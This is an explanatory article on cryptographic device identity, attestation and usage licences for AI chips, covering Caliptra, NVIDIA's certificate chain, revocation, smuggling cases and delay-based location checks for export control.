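# Device identity and usage permissions built into AI chips and clusters

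## What identity and permission mean for an AI chip

Device identity and usage permission are two credentials for the processors that train and run AI systems. A device identity is a secret key unique to one chip. The maker sets the key at manufacture and vouches for it with a certificate. A usage permission is an authorisation to run the chip, which someone can later renew or withdraw. Phones and servers have used versions of both for years. Since about 2024, researchers and legislators, many of them in the United States, have been asking whether the same techniques could show where exported AI chips are, and perhaps disable any that are where they shouldn't be.

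### The hardware

An accelerator, which people in the field usually just call a chip, is a processor built for AI training or for inference (running a trained model). The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU. Accelerators sit on boards inside a server, a computer with its own ordinary processor, memory and network ports. Servers are mounted in a rack, a cabinet with shared power and cooling. A cluster is many racks on one fast network, working on the same job. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a leading developer training a system on more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. In a cluster that large, some chips are always failing and technicians are always replacing them.

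A smaller, invented fleet can serve as a worked example. One operator buys 9,216 accelerators and installs them in 128 racks of 72. It keeps part of the fleet for its own work, rents out the rest, and later sells some of the chips.

A chip's maker can update its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls it beneath the operating system. A common security feature called Secure Boot prevents the chip from starting if its firmware lacks a valid signature. Chips can also contain one-time fuses, microscopic elements in the silicon that each store a single bit, which the factory can switch from 0 to 1 but nobody can switch back. Makers can use these fuses for values that must last as long as the chip, such as a serial number or the secret from which the chip derives its key. The fuses and a small amount of code that nobody can rewrite often form the chip's root of trust,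 the small part that must work correctly because every other security check depends on it.

### A challenge and a response

A key pair is two linked numbers. The private key, *sk*, stays inside the chip, and the public key, *pk*, can be shared with anyone. The chip signs a message *m* by computing a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* and every bit of *m* is unchanged. Computing *sk* from *pk* would take far more computing power than anyone has.

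A valid signature shows that the holder of some key signed the message, but not whose key it was. So the chip's maker issues and signs a certificate, a short file that contains the chip's public key and serial number. Other certificates authenticate the maker's key in turn.

Suppose an auditor wants to check chip 0417 of the invented fleet.

1. The auditor's server, acting as verifier, picks a long random number and sends it to the chip. This is a nonce, a number used once.
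2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware it is running, a short value that comes out differently if the firmware differs at all.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the fingerprint together, and returns the signature, the fingerprint and its certificate.
4. The verifier checks that the maker signed the certificate, that the signature fits the public key in it, that the nonce is the one it has just sent, and that the fingerprint matches firmware the maker has approved.

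The signed answer is called an attestation. Each of the four checks prevents a different trick. Without the certificate check, a laptop with a home-made key could pose as chip 0417. Without the nonce, the operator could record a good answer in January and replay it in June, when the chip is in another country. Without the fingerprint, a genuine chip running doctored firmware would pass. NVIDIA offers a commercial version of this exchange in its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, where NVIDIA's server checks the attestation.

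A chip's identity is reliable only if its private key stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if an owner can copy the key from one chip to another, the second chip can answer challenges as the first from a different location. Even with a perfect attestation, the auditor still doesn't know whether the operator is allowed to run chip 0417.

### Why one credential cannot do both jobs

A chip's identity is which chip it is, and this stays the same from manufacture until the chip is scrapped, whoever owns it. Its permission covers whether it may run, for whom, and until when, and hardly counts as permission if nobody can change it. A car similarly keeps its chassis number for life, while its registration changes with its keeper.

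Usage permissions come in several forms. Some are just entries in a cloud provider's account system. The form that matters most for regulation is the chip licence, a signed file that the chip itself checks. In the designs that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the file grants an allowance, an amount of computing work, and the chip shuts down or slows once it has used the allowance up. The file also carries the ID of the one chip it is for. Without that ID, a single licence would unlock all 9,216 chips in the invented fleet. So a permission has to refer to an identity, whereas an identity has no need to refer to any permission. (A chip licence is also a different thing from an export licence, a government's authorisation to ship a product abroad. The chip reads the first; the second binds the exporter.)

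Suppose identity and permission were combined, so that each chip in the hypothetical fleet had a single certificate that named the operator, certified the chip's key, and gave the chip permission to run while the certificate was valid. If chip 0417 is stolen, the issuer cancels its certificate and the chip stops. But that certificate was also the only thing that tied the key to chip 0417. If the chip later turns up in a broker's warehouse, it can still sign a nonce, but every verifier has to reject the signature, so the owner can't prove that this is the stolen chip when that proof would be useful. If the owner gets the chip back, the issuer must create a new identity for it, and the old repair and inspection records stay under the cancelled one.

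A legitimate sale can also make a chip hard to trace. The certificate names the seller, so the buyer needs a new one, which here means a new identity. The seller removes one chip from its inventory and the buyer adds one, but no credential links the two entries. From the inventories alone, an auditor cannot tell whether the seller sold the chip to the buyer, or the chip was smuggled and the buyer bought a different one.

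A permission should expire quickly, so that a chip stops soon after its issuer declines to renew, while an identity should outlast the hardware. If a combined certificate lasts thirty days, a month-long outage at the issuer leaves the operator with 9,216 working chips that cannot prove their identity. If it lasts ten years, the issuer can't rely on expiry to stop a smuggled chip.

A chip's identity is permanent, with one exception. If someone extracts the chip's private key, the maker has to declare that key untrustworthy, because copies of it may be in use elsewhere to answer challenges. The key then no longer counts as evidence of the chip's identity, but this doesn't affect whether the chip may run. If identity and permission have separate credentials, a verifier can tell which one was cancelled.

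### The parties and what they want

The maker designs and sells the chip and signs its certificate. The owner holds title to it, the operator runs the data centre, and the tenant rents computing time there. The issuer signs the usage permissions, and the verifier checks attestations. One company can fill several of these roles. The operator of the invented fleet is also its owner, and NVIDIA is both maker and verifier in Fleet Intelligence. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the issuer would be either the manufacturer or a regulator.

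Makers want to sell to as many customers as the law allows, but they also have their own commercial uses for such mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming GPUs in bulk for AI training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service, and suggest that a maker could use hardware checks to keep its product lines separate. Makers are less keen on government mandates. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking duties in a pending US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment,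 so the claim rests on one interested party's memory of a conversation. It became easier to believe on 30 November, when NVIDIA announced that it would require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are.

Owners and operators want chips that run without interruption, and owners also want to be able to resell them. Firms further down the supply chain mostly want to know what they must do to get a shipment approved. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server seller with a hub in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle" and said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped win approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

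A tenant wants assurance that the rented chip is genuine and that nobody, including the verifier, can read the tenant's model or data. The issuer wants permissions that nobody can forge, copy to a second chip or use twice. The verifier wants answers it can rely on even when the person holding the chip wants to deceive it. This last requirement is unusual because much of hardware security protects a machine's user against outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker and have physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

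How hard that attacker will try depends on the setting, and CNAS distinguished three. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. CNAS noted that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. A scheme that works well between a chip maker and its regular customers may therefore give very little protection against a smuggling ring or a hostile state.

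### What the schemes are for

Proponents most often start with theft and diversion, in which a legally sold chip reaches a user or country not authorised to have it. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that neither exporters nor US officials could reliably tell who holds a chip after it leaves the country. It cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

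An identity check on the day of the inspection would also have passed the chips, since they were presumably genuine and in the right building. A second check some weeks later might have revealed a problem if the chips failed to answer, or took longer to answer than the distance to the building would explain. A permission that needed regular renewal could have stopped the chips, but only if the issuer knew something was wrong by the time renewal was due. The issuer needs accurate information to decide which permissions to withhold, and much of it has to come from identity checks and inspections.

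A second purpose is to enforce the conditions of an export. Today's US controls cover all shipments above certain performance levels, whoever the customer is. CNAS argued that a licence enforced by the chip would let regulators set conditions on particular users and uses instead. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that governments would want extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before rolling back any controls, and think it more feasible that the mechanisms would keep controls from being extended to more countries. This second use seems more realistic, given how far commercial hardware is from withstanding attacks by a determined owner.

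The third purpose is to support agreements on AI development. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed adding mechanisms to accelerators with the stated aim of international governance. O'Gara and colleagues argue that enforceable licences would give rival developers and countries more confidence that the others were complying. This is the most demanding use, since the party trying to tamper with the chip may be a government.

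All three purposes raise the same worry about power. CNAS itself cited the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that let officials reach private data, as an example to avoid. An attestation need not reveal much more than a serial number and a firmware version. But a chip licence lets its issuer switch off someone else's computer, and even good cryptography does not determine who should be able to do that.

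### From the proposals of 2024 to the end of 2026

The main proposal in CNAS's first report, published in January 2024, was a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, it held a current "operating license". Many of the parts already existed on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. CNAS estimated that the remaining work, mainly protection against tampering, would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of serious effort. It suggested starting with firmware updates for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion, and acknowledged that any such scheme would also need a way to track who owns each chip and, in some settings, physical inspections.

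Gabriel Kulp of the research organisation RAND and colleagues proposed licensing for AI chips in the same year. O'Gara and colleagues summarise the scheme as having three components, which are the licence, a meter that measures how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Kulp and colleagues also proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. In April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described offline licensing, in which a chip stops unless it holds a valid licence. According to the paper, a firmware update could add this within a year to chips that already had the right security features.

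Legislators have taken up the more modest half of the idea. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that the Chip Security Act had cleared its last hurdle for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the House committee's version of March 2026, in which the duty is to make diversion detectable and periodic on-site audits would count as a "chip security mechanism".

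At the end of 2026, identity checks are in commercial use. NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence service covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, though the service supports attestation only on the company's two newest chip generations. NVIDIA will require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the service. Licences that a chip enforces on a regulator's behalf are still only proposals. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a processor.

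## Giving a chip an identity and having it prove it

When an auditor checks chip 0417, the result depends on a secret number that only the chip should have. Someone has to put that number into the chip without keeping a copy. The maker then has to certify the matching public key, and not an impostor's key. An error at either step is hard to find later because a well-forged identity passes the same checks as a real one.

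Chip makers publish little about how they do this, but there is a complete public design called Caliptra, a small root of trust that designers can build into a larger processor. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an open-source hardware group, publishes the specification, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA. AMD has committed to using Caliptra in its server chips, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips. Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon and produces its keys and certificates within 200 milliseconds of starting, so neither space nor speed is much of an obstacle to using it.

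### Setting the secret

Caliptra's secret is a 512-bit random number, which the factory burns into one-time fuses. There are two ways to generate it.

A machine outside the chip can generate the secret number, which factory equipment then injects into the chip. The machine is usually a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that handles keys. The maker can test it thoroughly and use it for many products. But the secret briefly exists outside the chip, and CHIPS Alliance asks makers to consider whether the injection equipment could leak it or write it to several chips. Chips with the same secret would also have the same private key.

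Alternatively, the chip can generate the number itself. The factory puts the chip into a manufacturing mode and sends a request through its test port. Permanent code on the chip confirms the mode, takes 512 bits from a built-in random number generator and passes them to the circuit that controls the fuses. However, if a design fault made the generator's output predictable, an attacker might guess the keys of a whole product line, and nobody could replace them because burned fuses can't be reset. Generation on the chip still looks like the better choice for a chip that must one day prove its identity to a suspicious regulator, since no outside machine has to handle the secret and fewer people get a chance to copy it.

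With either method, the fuses hold only a scrambled version of the secret number. The key that unscrambles it is built into the circuit and is the same in every chip of that design. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles the number, derives the first key from it and erases the unscrambled copy. A thief who read one chip's fuses would therefore also need the design-wide key to recover the number.

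Instead of storing its secret, a chip can rebuild it using a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on microscopic variations in the silicon. Some designs use memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip and mostly repeats on the same chip. The chip corrects the few bits that changed and rebuilds its secret from the corrected pattern. Someone who reads the chip while it has no power can't find the secret, because it isn't stored. Fuses protect better against accidental loss, because temperature and age alter the pattern, and a chip that can no longer rebuild its secret has lost its identity. Once the chip has the secret, it derives and uses its keys in the same way as a chip with fuses.

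*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) extends the use of physical variation by identifying a GPU from small differences in its memory timing. An ordinary tenant can measure these differences, even on a consumer card, without special hardware or a key from the manufacturer. But a timing profile isn't a secret, so on its own it seems a weak substitute for a private key when the operator may want to deceive.

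### Certifying the key

The chip uses the secret to derive a key pair, which the Caliptra specification calls the initial device identity. It then creates a certificate signing request, a short file that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key, which never leaves the chip. Factory equipment reads this file and sends it to the maker's signing service, which returns a certificate.

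The weak point is the connection between the chip and the signing service. The signature on a request shows that the sender holds the private key, but not that the sender is a chip. An attacker who controls the connection can replace the chip's request with one for a key on a laptop, and the maker will certify the laptop as a genuine accelerator. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the first version of Caliptra did not prevent this by itself. Version 2.0, from July 2025, protects the requests from being altered, but the maker is still responsible for securing the factory as a whole.

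The maker can't renew this certificate, and its end date is the last second of the year 9999, so in practice it never expires. Caliptra's certificates also carry two signatures, one conventional and one designed to withstand quantum computers, which is a sensible precaution because the certificates may have to outlast several generations of cryptography.

### Deriving keys in layers

A permanent identity helps trace a chip, but anyone who copied the secret at the factory can impersonate that chip for the rest of its life. Caliptra therefore uses the initial identity key almost only to certify another key, and builds a chain of further keys below it. The method comes from a standard by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security.

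Let *f* be a one-way function, so that anyone can compute its output from its inputs but nobody can feasibly work backwards, and let *h* give the fingerprint of a piece of firmware. In simplified form, the chip computes four values:

- *s*₀ = *f*(*U*), where *U* is the secret from the factory.
- *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *E*), where *E* is a set of random bits that the owner may program.
- *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *h*(*F*₁), *d*), where *F*₁ is the first firmware that the chip loads and *d* records its security state, including whether its debugging port is open.
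- *s*₃ = *f*(*s*₂, *h*(*F*₂)), where *F*₂ is the main firmware.

The chip makes one key pair from each value. The initial identity key comes from *s*₀, the local identity key from *s*₁, and firmware-specific keys from *s*₂ and *s*₃. Each private key signs the certificate for the next public key.

A change to any input changes every value derived from it. If an attacker alters one bit of the main firmware, the chip computes a different *s*₃ and can no longer sign with the old key. The early stages of start-up also hide their values from later stages, so an attacker who takes over the main firmware may learn *s*₃ but can't work back to *s*₂ or the identity keys. After the maker repairs the firmware, the chip derives a new *s*₃ that the attacker doesn't have. The security state *d* guards against someone opening the debugging port and presenting the chip as locked. The chip clears its secrets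 before the port opens, and its firmware certificate records the state.

These firmware certificates also contain the fingerprints, so a verifier can learn from the chain alone which firmware the chip started. The last two certificates in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network cards also contain firmware fingerprints, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

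The owner's random bits, *E*, protect against theft of the factory secret before delivery. Suppose a worker at a testing firm copied the factory secret of chip 0417 in the invented fleet. The thief can compute *s*₀ and answer any challenge that relies on the initial identity. When the chip arrives, the operator has it program *E* into 32 bytes of reserved fuses. After a restart, the chip has a new local identity key. The thief doesn't know *E*, so he can't compute *s*₁. The operator records the new public key and from then on accepts chip 0417 only under that key.

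This works only if the owner enrols the chip carefully. The thief still has the initial identity key and can use it to sign a certificate for an invented local key. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns owners not to rely on the initial identity alone during enrolment, when a remote attacker might intercept the connection and register a forged key. A technician who enrols the chip over a direct cable in the owner's building has better evidence that the local key is genuine than a certificate provides. After enrolment, the owner should reject any other local key for that chip unless the chip is enrolled again. The scheme offers no protection if someone reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair.

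An owner who doesn't want the extra work can leave these fuses blank. The chip still derives a local identity key, but that key is no safer than the initial one. Fuse space is limited, so a later buyer may be unable to add new bits.

The benefit goes almost entirely to the owner. An outside verifier that relies only on the maker's certificates would accept the thief's invented local key, because a genuine initial identity key signed it. To distinguish that key from one the operator enrolled, the verifier would need the operator's list of enrolled keys and a reason to trust it. A regulator who suspects the operator has no such reason, so for export enforcement the security of the factory secret matters much more than anything the owner adds later.

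OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes another open design with a separate owner identity. This identity depends on both the device and its owner, and is meant to stay the same as long as that ownership lasts.

### NVIDIA's five certificates

NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs have a proprietary system with similar parts. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of it by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver on a server with H100 GPUs and recording what passed between the driver and the hardware. They found that each GPU has a device identity key in its fuses, which only a security processor on the chip can access. The GPU derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs reports with that key. The paper describes no stage at which the owner can add random bits.

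Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Who or what signs it | Where the verifier gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key signs its own certificate | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | The starting point for all the others |
| Model | Root key | Driver | A product line |
| Provisioner | Model key | Driver | The NVIDIA authority that certifies individual chips |
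| Device identity | Provisioner key | GPU | One particular GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU's device identity key | GPU | The key that signs this GPU's reports |

With intermediate certificates, a factory can certify chips without access to NVIDIA's root key, the most valuable key in the system. For a comparable chain in its network switch trays, NVIDIA describes a provisioning authority at each manufacturing facility. If GPU production works the same way and a thief steals one facility's signing key, NVIDIA can cancel that facility's certificate without affecting chips from elsewhere. All the genuine chips from that facility would also fail verification, however, because a verifier couldn't distinguish them from fakes certified with the stolen key.

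### The verifier's steps

NVIDIA designed the procedure mainly for a tenant who distrusts the cloud operator. The tenant's verifier runs in a confidential virtual machine, a rented virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator can't read it. The steps are as follows, though the software can do some of them in a different order.

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it with a request for a report. The driver passes both to the GPU.
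2. The GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report has 64 records for measurements of firmware and configuration, along with data that identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware.
3. The verifier checks the certificate chain up to the root, and then checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online service whether anyone has revoked the certificates in the chain.
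5. The verifier downloads the reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report and compares the measurements with them.

In step 3, the verifier must replace the root certificate with a copy it obtained elsewhere. Three of the five certificates come from the driver, and an operator who controls the driver could supply a complete set of forged certificates in which every signature matched and only the false root revealed the forgery.

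In step 4 the online service can return "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. A verifier that stores such a response and uses it until it expires could accept an identity for up to a day after NVIDIA revoked it. Sites without an internet connection face a longer delay. NVIDIA offers them a local service, Trust Outpost, which stores revocation data and reference values on the customer's premises, according to *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The local copy doesn't include revocations made since its last update.

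For step 5, NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files, and the verifier checks their certificates against another locally stored root. A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released, but the firmware may still have flaws, and NVIDIA may no longer recommend it.

A customer can run all these checks themselves or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the nonce, so the customer can confirm it belongs to the current request. Intel has a competing service that can verify NVIDIA GPUs locally, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. A regulator could write its own verifier but would still have to trust NVIDIA for the certificates, revocation data and list of approved firmware.

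If every step succeeds, the verifier knows that the GPU was made by NVIDIA and is running approved firmware. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which uses the procedure in a system for confidential AI, the verifier also knows that a GPU of the H100's generation is in confidential-computing mode.

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only writes its findings to a log that nobody reads. It has to grant or refuse something, such as access to the network or to a customer's data. A false failure can then keep a healthy chip out of service until the operator has investigated it. If one check in a thousand failed by mistake, the operator of the invented fleet would have about nine such chips to investigate after each full round. Trusted Computing Group warns that a single false signal could condemn hardware worth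 millions. An operator who sees too many false alarms will be tempted to ignore the real ones too.

### When someone has physical access

All of this assumes that private keys stay private. According to SecurityWeek, research teams reported in 2025 that attackers with physical access to a server could extract protected secrets, including Intel attestation keys, and one team said its findings also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the server's processor. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. AMD planned no mitigations, although it did supply some for a separate physical-access flaw disclosed in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026).

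The replies are reasonable if the customer is a tenant and the cloud operator guards its building well, but they are less reassuring for export control, where the operator may be the attacker. Caliptra has a similar limit, since its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

### Why an operator may add its own certificate

So far, only the maker's signature has made an identity valid. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that develops shared designs for data-centre equipment, has a draft specification that would let other parties certify the same device. Engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA have contributed to the draft. Several parts are still blank, including those on how a verifier would discover a device's keys and how the rules would apply to confidential computing.

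The simplest reason for an operator to issue its own certificates is convenience. A large data centre has processors, network cards and storage from many makers, each with its own root certificate. If the operator checks every device on arrival and then certifies it, the operator's verifiers need only one root.

The operator also becomes less dependent on the makers' security. Suppose that in the invented fleet the operator certifies all 9,216 accelerators on delivery, and two years later a thief steals the maker's signing key. The thief can now create convincing maker's certificates for fake chips, but the operator's verifiers don't accept those certificates, so the existing fleet continues to work. The operator had to trust the maker only on the day it issued its own certificates. However, it can no longer tell from the maker's certificate whether new deliveries are genuine.

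In a device with layered keys, the operator must also decide which key to certify. The local identity key in Caliptra depends on the factory secret and the owner's random bits, so its certificate stays valid after any firmware update, and a thief who copied the factory secret before delivery cannot derive the key. A key further down also depends on the firmware. If the operator certifies that key, a verifier can confirm that the chip still has the first firmware and the owner configuration it had when the operator issued the certificate, without also comparing measurements. But after a single update to that firmware, the operator of the invented fleet would have to issue 9,216 new certificates. An operator that updates firmware often would do better to certify the local identity key and check the measurements separately.

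Issuing the certificate raises the same problem as in the factory, because a standard signing request doesn't prove which device sent it. In the draft, the device solves this by putting the request inside a second signed message. The operator sends a nonce, and the device returns the request, the nonce and a list of the inputs from which it derived the key. It signs the whole package with an attestation key covered by an existing certificate, normally the maker's. The operator checks the package, signs a certificate and loads it into a storage slot on the device. A verifier can later specify which slot the device should use, so the maker's and operator's certificates can coexist, and a tenant could have a slot too.

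Not all current hardware allows this. In its March 2026 documentation on external roots of trust (separate security chips that protect other components), NVIDIA rules out attestation certificates from any other issuer. An operator with such parts can still keep a private list of the public keys it has inspected and accepts. This gives much the same protection if the maker's key is later stolen, but the operator has to distribute the list to every verifier.

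### Expiry, revocation and deactivation

A certificate can stop being usable in three ways, which differ in who causes the change and whether it lasts.

| | Expiry | Revocation | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The end date passes | The issuer cancels the certificate | The device's configuration changes, so it derives a different key |
| Who has to act | Nobody | The issuer | Whoever changes the configuration |
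| How the verifier finds out | From the date in the certificate | From a revocation list or an online service | The device can't sign with the certified key |
| Can the certificate become usable again? | No, the issuer has to sign a new one | Normally not | Yes, if the old configuration returns |
| Does it stop someone with a stolen copy of the key? | After the end date | Yes, if verifiers check for revocation | No |

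Deactivation follows from the way the chip derives its keys. Suppose the operator has certified a key that depends on the first firmware of chip 0417. When the operator installs a new version of that firmware, the chip derives a different key. The old certificate has not expired and its signature is still valid, but the chip no longer has the matching private key. If the operator later goes back to the old version, the chip derives the old key again and the old certificate works.

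The Open Compute Project points out this reactivation and says an issuer who wants to cancel a certificate permanently must use a separate mechanism, such as a revocation list. Its draft does not cover revocation. Caliptra can reduce the risk of accidental reactivation by blocking firmware older than a permitted version, but this doesn't help if the changed input was something other than firmware.

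A stolen key is the more serious problem. If an attacker extracted the private key while the chip was running the old firmware, the March update stops the chip from using that key but has no effect on the attacker's copy. The copy still matches an unexpired certificate with a valid signature, so a verifier that accepts the old certificate will mistake the attacker for chip 0417. The attacker can keep impersonating the chip until the certificate is revoked or expires, or the verifier removes the key from its own list of accepted keys.

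Caliptra's initial and local identity certificates both run to the year 9999, although the certificate for the first firmware key takes its dates from the firmware's own files. Because the identity certificates effectively never expire, a stolen identity key's certificate has to be revoked. CHIPS Alliance recommends that makers run an online status service for their initial identity certificates. There is no general service for the local certificates, so an owner has to keep a list of accepted ones or revoke a certificate higher up the chain, which would also reject other chips.

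If a chip's identity is compromised and the maker revokes its certificate, every verifier that checks the certificate's status will reject the genuine chip as well as the thief. The revocation is permanent, and the maker can't simply give the chip a new secret because the old one is in fuses. The chip may still compute perfectly, and an operator that had already enrolled a local key with its own random bits can continue to recognise it internally. A regulator or buyer who relies on the maker's certificate has to use paperwork and physical inspection instead.

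### What a valid identity does not prove

Even with sound keys and current certificates, an attestation doesn't prove who owns the chip. The maker's certificate dates from the factory and doesn't record later sales. Caliptra can report the fingerprint of an owner's key, which the chip uses to check firmware, but that only shows whose firmware the chip accepts. The company behind that key may have leased the machine, or sold it without changing the settings.

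An attestation also doesn't prove who is using the chip or what they are using it for. NVIDIA's measurements cover the driver, the firmware and the configuration, so a GPU training a language model and one simulating the weather can produce the same measurements. To learn about the workload, a verifier needs evidence from the software running on the server or from records of the computation.

Attestation also doesn't prove where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* makes this point about NVIDIA's mechanisms, and the Trusted Computing Group lists installation in the expected data centre among the facts a cloud operator must establish from its own records. The nonce doesn't help, because the operator can receive the challenge on a server in Malaysia, forward it to a chip in another country and send back a genuine signature. Every certificate and measurement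 would pass, and only the longer response time might reveal the relay.

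## Checking which chips an operator has and where they are

An attestation shows that one genuine chip answered a challenge. An inventory audit challenges every chip on a list and records which ones answer. If the auditor also times the answers, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away each chip could be. The audit can't switch off a missing chip, so people have to impose any consequence. For example, the maker could refuse the operator's next order.

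### Labels and site visits

The older method is to send an inspector to the building with a list of serial numbers. If finding and reading each label took two minutes, one inspector would need 307 hours, almost eight working weeks, to check the invented fleet, and the operator could move chips between rooms in that time. Anyone can also peel off a label and stick it on something else.

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a co-founder of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the maker's servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their end user, and passed many of them on to China in unmarked boxes.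 At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in spring 2025. The indictment doesn't name the server maker, but FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro Computer.

The servers were supposed to be in storage in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with non-working replicas to prepare for an audit by the server maker in August 2025. The defendants then allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto some of the replicas and reused them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. No court has yet tested these accusations, and the Department of Justice does not state whether the replicas fooled either set of inspectors.

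A replica server has no chip and therefore no private key, so it can't answer an inspector's challenge by signing a nonce. One genuine server among the replicas wouldn't help the smuggler much, because each of its chips can sign only with its own key. But equipment in a warehouse is usually boxed and unpowered, so a legitimate owner's spare servers can't answer a challenge either. The inspector has to unpack some of the servers, plug them in and challenge them.

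The number of chips an inspector needs to test depends on the size of the fraud. Suppose a fleet of about 9,200 chips is still in storage and replicas have replaced half of them. An inspector who tests ten chips at random has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one replica. If replicas have replaced only 1% of the fleet, or 92 chips, testing a hundred at random gives a 63% chance. An inspector could therefore expose fraud on the scale that prosecutors allege in a brief visit, by powering up a few chips and challenging them to prove their identity. Detecting small thefts reliably would require testing every chip.

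Checking buyers before a sale is a different kind of protection. In a second case that month, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three people sought chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reported NVIDIA's response that its due diligence had worked because the would-be smugglers got no GPUs from NVIDIA. It may have worked in that case, but due diligence ends with the sale, and in the first case the buyer allegedly used false documents to pass the seller's internal approval.

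Makers count chips at customers' sites too. The US and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for more than a year over suspected diversion, which the company denies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and counted every GPU. Even a perfect count shows only where the chips were that day. The maker has to count again to know where they are a month later, and doing so over a network is much cheaper than in person.

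### Locating a chip by signal delay

An auditor can work out the maximum distance to a chip by using a server with a known location and an accurate clock. The server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and returns the signature, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 ms, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

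In general, if the round trip takes *T* milliseconds and the chip needs at least *p* milliseconds to produce its answer, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

*d* ≤ 200 × (*T* − *p*) / 2.

An auditor who doesn't know *p* can set it to zero, which makes the limit looser but still correct.

The formula gives an upper limit on the chip's distance because signals can't travel faster than light, but many things can slow them down. Cables follow indirect routes, and data waits at routers when the network is busy. The operator can also add delay on purpose, but this makes the chip look further away than it is, so it can't help pass off a distant chip as a nearby one.

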